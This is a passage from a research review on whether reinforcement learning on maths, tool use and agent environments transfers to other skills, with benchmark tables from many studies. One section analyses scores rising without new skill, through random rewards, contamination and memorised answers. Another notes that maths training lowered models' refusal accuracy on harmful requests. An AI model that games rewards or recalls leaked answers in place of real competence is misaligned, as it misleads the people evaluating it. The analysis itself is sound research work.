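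A simpler explanation for part of the contrast is that Gemma learned very little maths from this training, so it had little to transfer. It had also already been trained as an assistant, so practice at answering questions could help it less and harm it more. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of the model family from that of the stage of training. A run that started from Gemma's pretrained version would help to separate them.

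The two Qwen columns show results from two groups that ran nearly the same experiment. The second group also found gains on LiveCodeBench, GPQA and AIME, but they were smaller. On IFEval and HaluEval, the first group found small gains and the second found clear losses. The untrained model, with the same weights, scored 10.7% on ACPBench in the first experiment and 54.3% in the second, which supports the suspicion that most of the first group's gain there had nothing to do with planning.

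Cheng, Huang and colleagues also looked at individual answers, including those to a ToolUse problem where the task is to get five facts about axolotls. The base Qwen model made the single correct call to a fact-finding tool. The maths-trained model made the same call but failed to stop there. It went on to write a request for the tool's output, simulate more of the conversation and repeat the call, so the grader marked it wrong even though it had chosen the right tool.

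The trained model's error on one HaluEval example is harder to attribute to format, because its answer was in exactly the required form. The question was which of two magazines started first. The background text dated *Arthur's Magazine* to the 1840s, and the models had to judge whether the proposed answer, *First for Women*, was false. The base model correctly answered yes, but the trained model answered no.

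Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training raised its score on CodeContests, a test of competitive programming, from 23.6% to 30.2%, but its ToolUse and IFEval scores fell slightly further. Maths training also made both Qwen and Gemma less accurate at refusing harmful requests. On WildGuardTest, Qwen's score fell from 74.0% to 66.3% and Gemma's from 77.1% to 75.9%.

### A good method that stops at harder problems

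Transfer can fail even when the subject stays the same. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on puzzles about strings of digits. The model received a function's code and one of its outputs, and had to find two inputs that would produce that output. A function might replace each digit with the average of that digit and the next one, rounded down, so that many inputs can give the same output.

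A model can solve such a puzzle by derivation, choosing one or two digits and working out the rest from the function, or by enumeration, guessing whole strings and checking them. Enumeration quickly becomes impractical as the strings get longer, since there are a million strings of six digits. Both methods can earn the reward, so training gives the model no direct signal about which to use.

After 200 steps, the model solved about 91% of puzzles with functions it hadn't seen in training, and it used derivation about 85% of the time. Pang and Wang then made the puzzles harder:

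- When they asked for three to six inputs instead of two, accuracy stayed above 80%.
- When they used longer outputs, with or without asking for more inputs, derivation fell below half of the responses.
- When they used functions whose inputs and outputs had different lengths, derivation fell to 48% and accuracy to 6%.

In most of the failures, the model kept guessing digits until it ran out of tokens, even though a method it had used reliably on easier puzzles might have worked.

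To remedy this, Pang and Wang replaced half the training puzzles with ones where each output has exactly one possible input. The model then used derivation in 91% of its responses to the length-changing functions, and its accuracy rose a lot, even though the new puzzles weren't consistently harder and were less like the tests, which asked for several inputs. Guessing rarely works when only one string is right, so training on such puzzles rewards derivation more clearly. When these puzzles made up three quarters of the training, the model used derivation even more often but made more mistakes in carrying it out, and its accuracy was lower than with an even mix.

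A language model (Gemini-3.0-Flash) classified the methods and agreed with Pang and Wang's hand labels on 96 of 100 responses, so the change of method looks real. It is unclear how general the change is. Pang and Wang tried the same puzzles with two other models, but neither was much use for studying how a method spreads, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 27.1% accuracy on the ordinary puzzles after training and Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 97.8% after just 20 steps.

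The puzzles also had a small effect on maths. The average score over six tests was 35.1% before training, 35.9% after training on the original puzzles and 39.8% after training on the even mix. Most of the gain from the mix comes from three competitions with a total of 100 problems, where the model solved nine more. Nine problems are too few to show that derivation carried over to maths.

### Ways for a score to rise without new skill

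The choice of starting model can make skill appear to transfer when it doesn't, as can a low starting score. An early version of *Breaking Barriers*, by Hu and colleagues, compared Eurus-2-7B-PRIME, a model trained on maths and code, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and reported a gain of 46.32 points outside the training domains. The later version compares Eurus-2-7B-PRIME with Eurus-2-7B-SFT, which had already been through supervised fine-tuning, and reports a loss of 3.70 points.

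Reinforcement learning that uses a chat template (the standard markers that separate a user's words from the model's) can also raise a model's score just by getting the model used to the template. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that two Qwen2.5 base models did much worse with the official template than without it.

Another possibility is contamination, where test questions appeared in the pretraining text. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.60% of the problems in MATH500 from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.80% for Llama-3.1-8B. A model that has memorized a problem may also have memorized its solution, and further training might only make the model more likely to recall that solution.

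Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that Qwen2.5-Math models improved even with the random and wrong rewards mentioned earlier, which researchers call spurious, and with rewards that depended only on format. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH500 with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones, so nearly three quarters of the gain didn't require knowing which answers were correct. With spurious rewards, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and even Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025.

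Random rewards should push each answer up as often as down, so it isn't obvious how they could improve a model. One proposed explanation is clipping, the limit GRPO puts on how far a token's probability can move. With a limit of 0.2, a token that starts at 1% can rise only to 1.2% before the upward push stops. A token that starts at 90% would reach its upper limit at 108%, which is impossible, so its upward pushes never stop, while its downward pushes stop at 72%. On balance, the model then does more of what it already tended to do. In Qwen2.5-Math, that included reasoning in the style of code, which seems to help with maths.

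*Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the gains from random rewards in Qwen2.5-Math-7B to contamination, meaning that benchmark problems leaked into the model's training data. It reproduced those gains, but found little or no benefit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and only a slight gain in the already fine-tuned version of the Qwen model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that such rewards switch a model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. The best evidence for the contamination explanation comes from *Checking the Checkers*, which found that only correct rewards gave stable gains on a benchmark free of leaked problems.

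*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replies that its own training problems don't appear in the published list of sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This answers only part of the objection, because the main worry is about leaked test problems, and a list of sources can't rule out copies elsewhere on the web. Random rewards also sometimes work in other model families, which is a better reason to doubt that contamination explains everything. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The outcome depended sharply on whether the prompt also included an instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The prompts contained no real problem for the model to remember. The paper's explanation is that the instruction brings out useful behaviour the model already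 has, and some of the random updates reinforce it.

*Checking the Checkers* considers the dispute open because the experiments used different prompts, clipping and models. Which explanation is right matters less for transfer, because under all of them a score can rise a long way without the model learning anything from the content of its training problems.

### Which gains hold up

The evidence is strongest for transfer from maths to code. Scores on LiveCodeBench, which was designed to avoid leaked problems, rose in both studies of Qwen3-14B-Base, from a starting score of about 29%. They also rose when Hu and colleagues trained a small model on maths. That model already scored 84.2% on MATH500, so it could clearly present an answer before the training, but it is also built on a Qwen model. There is little sign of this transfer in other families, as Gemma gained only 0.3 points on LiveCodeBench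 and Llama-3.2-3B gained 0.5. None of these studies included a control with random rewards.

The gain in science is probably real for Qwen3-14B-Base, but its size is uncertain, since GPQA scores rose by 15.1 points in one study and 4.9 in the other. The base model already scored well above the 25% expected from guessing, so answer format is a less likely explanation for the gain here than on ACPBench.

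The gains in planning and reading comprehension are much more doubtful. CoQA scores an answer by how many words it shares with a reference answer, so a model can raise its score a lot by giving short answers. Gains in maths after training on games are also doubtful, at least on older tests. The second Qwen experiment contradicted the claim that reinforcement learning on maths leaves instruction-following intact.

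Some of the failures are doubtful for similar reasons. Maths training barely changed either model's score on HeadQA, the exam for healthcare specialists, but Cheng, Huang and colleagues scored that test by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers. The models had no chance to reason first, so better reasoning could hardly have affected the scores. On ToolUse, maths training lowered Qwen's score by 8.2 points and raised Gemma's by 9.3, but the test grades whether a model makes a particular call in a fixed form. Neither change is good evidence about whether the model could use tools over many steps to reach a goal.

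## Does training on reasoning problems make a model a better agent?

Training on reasoning problems alone seems to do little to make a model a better agent. If the model can use a tool during training, it gets better at using that tool in other subjects, and perhaps slightly better with other tools. Training on agent tasks has mostly had little effect on reasoning scores, although training a model to imitate an expert's actions lowered one score a lot.

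### Answering a question about a plan

ACPBench, the planning test in the maths experiments, consists of multiple-choice questions, so a model can answer them all correctly without carrying out a plan. To carry out a plan, a model has to choose an action, get the result, and use it to choose the next action.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the nationality of a film's director. The plan to look up the film and then the director is easy to describe, but a model that doesn't already know who the director is can't write the second query until it has read the result of the first. Letting the model start over many times, with one search per attempt, doesn't solve this.

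They therefore measure agents with PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt may include up to T rounds of interaction. If c of n recorded attempts succeeded, the estimate is

PASS@(k,T) = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For example, if 16 of 64 attempts succeed, the chance that at least one of two succeeds is 1 − 1128/2016, or 44%. When T is zero, the model has to answer from memory and the measure is the same as ordinary Pass@N. Any rise as T increases comes from interaction.

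Mistakes also matter more in agentic tasks than in reasoning problems. A model that chooses the right next step 95% of the time and never recovers from a wrong one will complete a 20-step task only 36% of the time.

Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning requires a system to carry out its plans as well as make them, so only tests in which the model acts give direct evidence of it. But because these tests supply the objective, a good score doesn't show whether the model would pursue objectives on inputs that don't give it one.

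### Maths with a code interpreter

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, trained Qwen2.5 models only on maths, but let them write and run Python programs and read the output. The models could do this up to five times per problem at first, and later up to ten. They earned one reward for a correct answer and another for correctly formatted tool calls. The researchers then tested the models on other subjects with the same Python interpreter. On a chemistry problem, for example, a model could write a program to calculate the pressures of gases at equilibrium.

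The scores are percentages.

| Model | GPQA | TheoremQA | WebInstruct | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no interpreter | 32.4 | 41.4 | 60.4 | 3.2 |
| 7B, interpreter but no training | 28.5 | 35.2 | 52.3 | 1.7 |
| 7B, trained with interpreter | 35.6 | 50.3 | 73.6 | 50.5 |
| 32B, no interpreter | 38.6 | 48.2 | 68.5 | 4.2 |
| 32B, interpreter but no training | 35.1 | 42.8 | 61.9 | 7.1 |
| 32B, trained with interpreter | 46.4 | 57.4 | 82.3 | 71.3 |

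Before training, access to the interpreter made the models worse on all three of the more general tests. After training on maths, the models with the interpreter did better than the models without it. Three 7-billion-parameter agents from other groups, also trained to use code on maths problems, averaged 48.9% to 52.1% on the general tests. The untrained model without an interpreter averaged 44.7%, so the gain doesn't depend on one group's method.

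The gains on GPQA are the best evidence of transfer here, since WebInstruct includes maths questions and TheoremQA is about applying theorems. The smaller model gained 3.2 points on GPQA and the larger one gained 7.8.

It's hard to say how much of this came from learning to use the tool, because the main comparison includes no model trained on the same problems without an interpreter, and maths training without tools can also raise GPQA scores. The untrained models in the table were also instruction-tuned, while the trained ones started from base models, so these aren't exact before-and-after comparisons.

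Chen and colleagues also tested their method without the two-part reward. The 7-billion-parameter model still scored 37.5% on AIME 2024, far above the untrained model, but only 60.2% on WebInstruct, about the same as the untrained model. The larger model showed the same pattern, with 57.2% on AIME and 68.9% on WebInstruct. In this setup, a model could get much better at competition maths with almost no gain on WebInstruct. Unreliable formatting of tool calls and answers may be part of the reason, though agents from other groups did well on WebInstruct with different methods.

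Running a program is also a mild form of action, because it doesn't change the problem and a model whose program fails can usually write another. Every test item is still a question with a fixed answer.

### Proofs, with and without a textbook

*Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Kong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of tool use. The researchers trained copies of one model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, on proof problems from 132 advanced maths textbooks. One copy received only the problem. Another could also consult the book the problem came from, with the exercise solutions removed. It had up to eight turns to view the table of contents, search for keywords and read whole sections. Three more copies received a fixed selection of text from the book and couldn't look for anything else.

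A different language model checked each proof against a reference solution eight times, and the proof earned the reward only if it passed every time. The copy that could consult the book also earned a bonus when it did so and its proof was correct, and the researchers adjusted the credit for each lookup based on whether that lookup seemed useful.

Before training, access to the book made the model slightly worse at proofs, just as the interpreter had made the Qwen models worse. It proved 51.5% of the test problems with the book and 55.7% without it. After training, the copy with the book proved 79.5% and the copy without it proved 68.5%. The copy with the book did use what it read. Its accuracy fell to 74.6% when the researchers deleted the section a problem came from and the eight sections around it, but barely changed when they deleted nine other sections at random.

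They then gave all the copies two tests outside maths. BrowseComp-Plus requires repeated searches through a collection of documents, and its search tool differed from the one used in training. CL-bench puts unfamiliar material in the prompt and tests whether the model can learn from it without using tools. The scores are again percentages.

| Training | BrowseComp-Plus | CL-bench, overall | CL-bench, following procedures |
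|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2 | 14.8 | 16.6 |
| Proofs without a book | 48.6 | 16.2 | 15.5 |
| Proofs with fixed text (three versions) | 48.2 to 49.9 | 14.4 to 15.5 | 14.9 to 16.4 |
| Proofs with a book to consult | 51.9 | 17.1 | 15.9 |

The copy trained without a book is the most direct test of whether reasoning training makes a model a better agent. It got much better at proofs and slightly worse at searching, as measured by BrowseComp-Plus. The changes on BrowseComp-Plus are small, and any one of them might be due to chance. But all four copies that never looked anything up during training did worse than the original model, and the only copy that did better had looked things up during training.

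On CL-bench, where the model only has to read and answer, proof training without a book produced more than half of the best copy's gain. All five trained copies got worse at following procedures. Kong and colleagues suggest that proof training rewards a valid argument, while procedural tasks require a model to follow a prescribed workflow and all its constraints.

### Reasoning data without tool use

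*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Alice AI Team, 2026) reports a similar problem with a much larger model. In the last stage of pretraining, Yandex, a Russian technology company, trained the model on long worked solutions to maths and programming problems. The model learned by imitating these solutions, so the result is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

An early version of the model had no examples of tool use in its pretraining. When the team gave it and a Qwen base model the same fine-tuning for agent work, it did substantially worse on most agent tests. Adding examples of tool use to the pretraining narrowed the gap a lot, and the new version matched or beat Qwen on some tasks. It also trained more stably and reached a higher level of performance in later reinforcement learning.

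The team gives no scores for this comparison, and two models from different companies differ in far more than tool-use data, so the improvement after adding the data is better evidence than the original gap. In separate experiments, about a billion tokens of search examples raised the BrowseComp-Plus score by roughly 3 points, and software engineering examples raised the score on a software engineering test by about the same amount.

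The finished model's results look more favorable to reasoning training. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 31.0% without the reasoning stage and 54.2% with it, after the same fine-tuning in both cases. However, by then the reasoning stage included tool use as well as worked solutions. If software engineering examples add only about 3 points, most of the 23-point gain must have come from something else, and practice at reasoning about code is an obvious candidate. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two figures come from different experiments.

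### Judging actions and taking them

In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare actions and then measured how well the models acted. (They are not the Liu and colleagues who trained agents in SciWorld.) They started with expert demonstrations in three simulated environments: ALFWorld (household tasks), WebShop (shopping) and ScienceWorld (science experiments). At each step, they paired the expert's action with one the untrained model had proposed, in random order. The model reasoned about which was better and earned a reward for choosing the expert's.

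The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The ScienceWorld figures are average scores out of 100, and the others are success rates in percent.

| Training | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, unfamiliar | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0 | 39.3 | 15.5 | 18.7 |
| Judging actions | 62.1 | 59.5 | 21.5 | 30.0 |
| Imitating the expert | 85.7 | 79.9 | 28.0 | 21.9 |
| Judging, then imitating | 89.8 | 83.6 | 32.0 | 32.9 |
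| Imitating, then reinforcement learning | 94.3 | 90.8 | 39.5 | 30.5 |
| All three | 96.2 | 91.5 | 42.8 | 34.6 |

Learning to judge actions made this model clearly better at taking them. In two of the environments, it helped much less than practice at producing the actions, though on ScienceWorld it helped more than imitation did. The same training helped Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a model from another family, less. Its success rate on familiar household tasks rose only from 11.9% to 16.9%, and its WebShop score fell slightly.

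So answering questions about plans is relevant to carrying them out. But these questions were about the same environments the model later had to act in, so the two tasks were much more alike than a maths problem and a task in a web shop.

### From acting to reasoning

Zhai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching a small set of paragraphs. They used GRPO on only 200 questions, none about maths, and then gave the model 100 problems from MATH-500 without the search tool. It solved 84 of them at least once in 64 attempts, the same number as before training, although it solved three new problems and no longer solved three others. Its scores with fewer attempts didn't change consistently, so the training doesn't seem to have made it more reliable at maths.

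The search training had only modest effects even on searching. On questions like the one about the film director, the number solved at least once rose from 77 to 81 out of 100. Zhai and colleagues argue that the agent gained new abilities, since it solved five questions that the original model never solved and failed only one that the original model had solved. But a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time by chance. The agent was also slightly less accurate than the original model on a single attempt, at 33.5% against 36.3%. Its advantage over supervised fine-tuning is more convincing. The agent solved nine questions that a model fine-tuned on expert searches for the same 200 problems didn't, and missed only one that the fine-tuned model solved.

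After Qwen3-8B learned to judge actions in ALFWorld, a household simulator, its GPQA-Diamond score rose from 51.5% to 53.4%. It also scored 87.7% on MATH-500, the highest of the models that Liu and colleagues tested. Imitating the expert lowered the GPQA-Diamond score to 44.6%.

The two studies' results probably differ mainly because of the form of the training. A model learning to judge actions reads a situation, reasons about it and picks one of two options, much like in a multiple-choice exam, whereas the search agent practised finding and combining facts. Ordinary reinforcement learning in the household simulator supports this explanation. That run began from the imitation-trained model and seems to have undone most of the damage to GPQA-Diamond, but it only returned scores on both reasoning tests to about where they were before imitation training, so the household tasks themselves don't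 explain the gain.

The two studies also started from different models, and the search training used a KL penalty and adjusted only a small set of added weights. The gain is small in any case, since 1.9 points on GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions is fewer than four questions.

### What reasoning training leaves out

Training on reasoning problems can improve how an agent thinks between actions. R1-Zero learned to check its work and try alternative approaches, which should help an agent interpret a search result or find out why a program failed. But agents also need several things that this training doesn't seem to provide.

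Training on reasoning problems can strengthen or weaken a model's habit of using tools, depending on whether the tool helps with those problems. When Kong and colleagues gave their model a textbook to consult but rewarded only correct proofs, its accuracy rose from 51.5% to 74.9%, while the share of attempts in which it opened the book fell from 36.9% to 6.7%, presumably because it no longer needed the book. With the bonus for consulting the book and the adjusted credit for lookups, it used the book in 58.4% of attempts and was even more accurate. With the code interpreter, the number of turns per problem rose from 1.6 to about 4 in the run that started from a base model, perhaps because a program is often the easiest way to solve a competition problem.

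Agents also have to keep track of a situation that changes. Unlike a maths problem, which stays the same while a model works on it, a customer's record changes when an agent edits it. In much of the tool-use data that Yandex added, agents had to track such changes as they found, created, updated and deleted records, passed information from one tool to the next, and checked the result. On the harder tasks, the model that produced the examples took about 27 steps on average.

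Recovering from errors is harder to measure. Liu and colleagues describe an agent in the household simulator that had learned only by imitation and kept repeating a failed action until the episode ended. An agent that had also learned to judge actions worked out what was wrong and corrected it. These are single examples that the researchers chose. They also ran an experiment on 400 pairs of actions, inserting a plausible argument for the wrong action into the model's reasoning. The original model followed the argument 82% of the time, compared with 28% after it had learned to judge actions. This experiment tested whether the model resists bad reasoning rather than whether it recovers from the consequences, but an agent that can't resist bad reasoning will probably struggle to recover from it.

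This evidence slightly favours the hope that training in one domain keeps competence narrow, because a developer who trained a model only on maths probably wouldn't get a capable agent by accident. But developers usually want agents, and the missing skills don't seem to take much data to add. Yandex's examples of working with records and searching came to about 8 billion tokens, compared with 17.5 trillion in the model's general pretraining.

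## Does an agent trained on one kind of work do better at another?

An agent trained on one kind of work often improves a little at others, but sometimes it gets worse. In small models, the gains on other work are a small fraction of the gain in the training environment. In the most striking report of transfer, a much larger model got better at fixing software after training on office tasks. That model was also trained to imitate another strong model, so the improvement may not come entirely from reinforcement learning.

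### Five simulated environments

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used GRPO to train separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in five simulated environments, then tested every copy in all five:

- WebShop, the shopping simulator
- SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with the help of a search engine
- TextCraft, a text game about crafting items from Minecraft
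- ALFWorld, the household simulator
- BabyAI, a grid world where the agent finds and moves objects

The table gives average scores out of 100 over eight attempts per task. Bold marks the environment each copy trained in.

| Training | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
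| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

On average, a copy gained 41.5 points in the environment it trained in and 3.4 points in environments it never trained in. Of the 20 scores in environments a copy hadn't trained in, 15 rose and five fell.

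More than half of the held-out gain comes from BabyAI, where copies of the model trained in other environments gained 10.6 points on average. They gained about 4 points each in TextCraft and WebShop, and lost 0.1 in SearchQA and 1.4 in ALFWorld. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI and TextCraft require little background knowledge, whereas ALFWorld and SearchQA require actions in a strict format and give little feedback. ALFWorld, for example, returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid action. BabyAI lists the valid actions at each step, so an agent might improve there just by learning to choose an action and state it cleanly, without learning anything about navigating a grid.

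The largest held-out gain, 18.5 points on WebShop after training on SearchQA, has a more convincing explanation. Both environments require an agent to write good search queries, so it could reuse that skill directly. In one example, the untrained model pasted the whole shopping request into the search bar and picked a product from the wrong category, while the trained model searched for the key details and found the right product.

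BabyAI training instead cut the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to BabyAI's lists of valid actions, which they think the agent came to depend on. But the same training raised the WebShop score of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, from 15.3 to 28.4. If the lists made agents dependent, the smaller model's score should have fallen too. The two models' scores moved in opposite directions in six of the 20 held-out combinations, although their average held-out gains were almost identical (3.3 and 3.4 points). The small average gain is therefore better established than the explanation for any one score.

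Agents generalized much better to harder tasks in the same environment. When Xi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model only on WebShop's easier tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5.

They also trained the model in two of the five environments, one after the other, for all 20 ordered pairs. Averaging their results gives a gain of 3.8 points in the three environments the model hadn't trained in, hardly more than after training in one. But the model mostly kept its earlier skills. An agent trained on WebShop and then TextCraft scored 86.3 on WebShop, compared with 86.5 before the TextCraft training. Developers can apparently add skills this way, but the agent doesn't get much better at tasks it hasn't practised.

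### When other skills get worse

Liu and colleagues, the Meta researchers who trained agents in SciWorld, got less encouraging results. Their other environments were ALFWorld, WebShop and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box across a grid. In their early experiments, scores in held-out environments dropped as training continued, so they looked for ways to preserve an agent's other skills.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so its scores there could hardly fall. The researchers therefore prepared two starting models. They gave the first, called the "short-start" model here, 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop. They gave the second, the "demonstration-start" model, supervised fine-tuning on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and on the original model's own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. They then trained copies of these models for 150 steps,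 each in a single environment, and repeated each run three times.

The table shows success rates in percent for the demonstration-start model, with the training environment again in bold.

| Further training | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 |
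| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** |

All 12 held-out scores fell, by a little over 4 points on average. The short-start model lost more. Its WebShop score dropped from 34.4% to about 15% after training in either ALFWorld or Sokoban, though its Sokoban score rose slightly after training in other environments.

These results seem to contradict those of Xi and colleagues, whose 7-billion-parameter model gained 5.7 points on WebShop after ALFWorld training. The models' starting points may explain much of the difference. Xi and colleagues began with ordinary assistant models, which could learn the basics of acting in an environment by training in any of them. Liu and colleagues began with models that had already had some of this practice, so they had less to gain from more training and had recently learned skills they could lose. The two groups also used different model families and scoring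 methods.

### Which environments do the least damage?

Training does not always transfer best between similar environments. SciWorld resembles ALFWorld in that the agent moves through rooms and manipulates objects, but ALFWorld training lowered the SciWorld score the most, to 10.0%, compared with 13.0% after Sokoban and 13.8% after WebShop. Liu and colleagues describe this as Sokoban leading to stronger generalization in SciWorld than ALFWorld does, although Sokoban training also lowered the SciWorld score.

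They propose two properties that predict the damage better than realism or similarity does. State information richness is the amount of text an agent has to process at each step, measured in characters. Planning complexity is the difficulty of putting together a long sequence of actions, which they estimate from the average length of the demonstration-start model's attempts, counting every failure as 50 steps.

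| Training environment | Characters per state | Average steps | Average change elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | −6.7 |

The two environments that do the least damage have both long states and long attempts, but four environments are too few to establish a pattern. The step count also mostly reflects how often the model fails. The starting model failed about 86% of its Sokoban puzzles, and those failures contribute 43 of the 44 steps in the average. Its successful solutions must have taken only about seven steps each on average.

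The agents that improved most in their own environment also tended to lose the most in others, which could explain the ranking without either property. To check this, Liu and colleagues trained the Sokoban agent for twice as long. Its gain in Sokoban rose to 68.4 points, more than the ALFWorld agent's gain in ALFWorld, but its average loss in other environments grew only from 3.7 to 4.7 points. So the amount learned isn't the whole explanation. However, the Sokoban agent's loss was now as large as the WebShop agent's, leaving only ALFWorld as a clear outlier.

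The evidence is better for state richness than for planning complexity, because Liu and colleagues directly varied only state richness. In half of the training episodes, they added irrelevant details to what the agent read, such as a remark that the wall is painted blue, and kept the task and reward the same. Compared with training without the details, 11 of 15 held-out scores were higher, three were lower and one was the same. The WebShop-trained agent, for instance, scored 25.8% in ALFWorld instead of 17.0%. That was the only one of the 15 scores to end above where it was before training, so the extra details mostly reduced the harm from training.

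### Thinking before acting, and learning from demonstrations

Liu and colleagues also repeated the training with step-by-step thinking switched off, so the agent gave its action directly. Gains in the training environment were larger than with thinking in three of the seven runs and smaller in four. Held-out scores mostly fell. The worst case was the demonstration-start model trained in ALFWorld, which scored 30.5% on WebShop with thinking and 1.0% without it. After SciWorld training, the ALFWorld score was 19.8% with thinking and 6.2% without.

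The researchers argue that an agent that acts directly can learn shortcuts that work only in its training environment, while one that has to reason is less likely to. That would explain the results, but they give no scores for the starting models with thinking off, so part of the gap may have existed before training. Three of the four held-out scores that rose without thinking were on Sokoban, so thinking may not help equally in every environment.

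The two starting models also show how demonstrations affect later forgetting. The demonstrations had included WebShop but not Sokoban. After Sokoban training, the short-start model's WebShop score fell from 34.4% to 15.0%, but the demonstration-start model's fell only from 38.3% to 34.0%. After WebShop training, the short-start model's Sokoban score barely changed, while the demonstration-start model's fell from 14.1% to 9.0%. Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning therefore seems to protect the skills it covers and make others easier to lose. Both findings could also help a developer who wants to limit transfer.

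### Negotiation

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, similar subject matter between tasks didn't protect an agent's skills, but agents may still benefit when two tasks call for the same kinds of decision. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in negotiation and scheduling. Working at Microsoft, the team trained a 4-billion-parameter model separately in six domains and tested each trained copy in all six. Across the six, the agent divides up items, haggles over a price, negotiates several terms of a job at once, or agrees on a meeting time.

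When two games had a similar structure, training on either one improved performance on the other. Training in one broad domain, where agents negotiate over several issues, improved performance in nearly all the others. Training on games whose structure resembled none of the rest did not improve performance on any other game. Transfer also depended on direction, so practising game A could help an agent play game B even if practising B did not help it play A.

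This agrees with the search example. Answering trivia questions and shopping are different subjects, but both require the agent to write a query and pick out the relevant result. ALFWorld and SciWorld share a subject, but that did little to help transfer in the experiments at Meta. However, structure is harder to define in advance than subject matter, and a researcher who sees the results first can attribute any gain to shared structure without explaining much.

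Hua and colleagues also had the model imitate reasoning in which an agent inferred what the other side wanted, acted, and predicted the reply. Models trained on the full reasoning did better in every environment and generalized better than models trained on the actions alone. This is a second piece of evidence that agents transfer more of what they learn when their training includes reasoning.

### From office work to software

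The environments and models so far are simple. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which has 122 billion parameters and uses about 10 billion for each token. They work at Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers and so benefits when a small, carefully made collection of tasks proves valuable.

The training collection contained 363 tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, web research, calendars and other office services. One such task is to review a company's software subscriptions and recommend which to renew, renegotiate or cancel. The agent has to find the contracts, collect usage figures from several services, make the prices comparable and notice which contracts are about to renew. A successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 turns of tool use. The collection included no software engineering,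 although tasks like these can involve short scripts, for example to read a spreadsheet.

In training, the model first imitated 3,000 successful attempts at the office tasks by Kimi K2.6, another company's model. Without this stage, it rarely completed enough of a task to earn a pass-or-fail reward. It then trained by reinforcement learning on all 363 tasks, with eight attempts per task and a reward for each attempt equal to the share of the task's criteria it met. The algorithm was GSPO, a relative of GRPO that compares the probabilities of whole responses rather than individual tokens.

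| Test | Before | After | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks kept out of training | 10.0% | 27.5% | 17.5 |
| Toolathlon (long tasks with many tools) | 22.2% | 31.8% | 9.6 |
| BFCL-V4 (calling functions correctly) | 55.7% | 59.2% | 3.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs and changes) | 20.5% | 26.3% | 5.8 |

SWE-Bench Pro runs tests on an agent's attempt to resolve an issue in a real software repository. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) report that scores on a second software benchmark also improved. They disclose that Toolathlon scores influenced the choice of base model and of the model to imitate, so the Toolathlon gain is a less independent test. No external scores affected the reward, the training settings or the choice of final checkpoint.

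Ritchie and colleagues didn't test the model after imitation alone, so it's impossible to say how much reinforcement learning contributed, particularly to the software result. Kimi K2.6 had presumably practiced programming a lot, and its habits from that work could have shown up in how it handled spreadsheets. If so, the Qwen model would have learned programming habits from examples that contained no software engineering.

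### Four ways of staying on track

Ritchie and colleagues propose four behaviours that a model could learn from office work and that would help it repair software. They illustrate each with tasks that the original model failed and the trained model passed.

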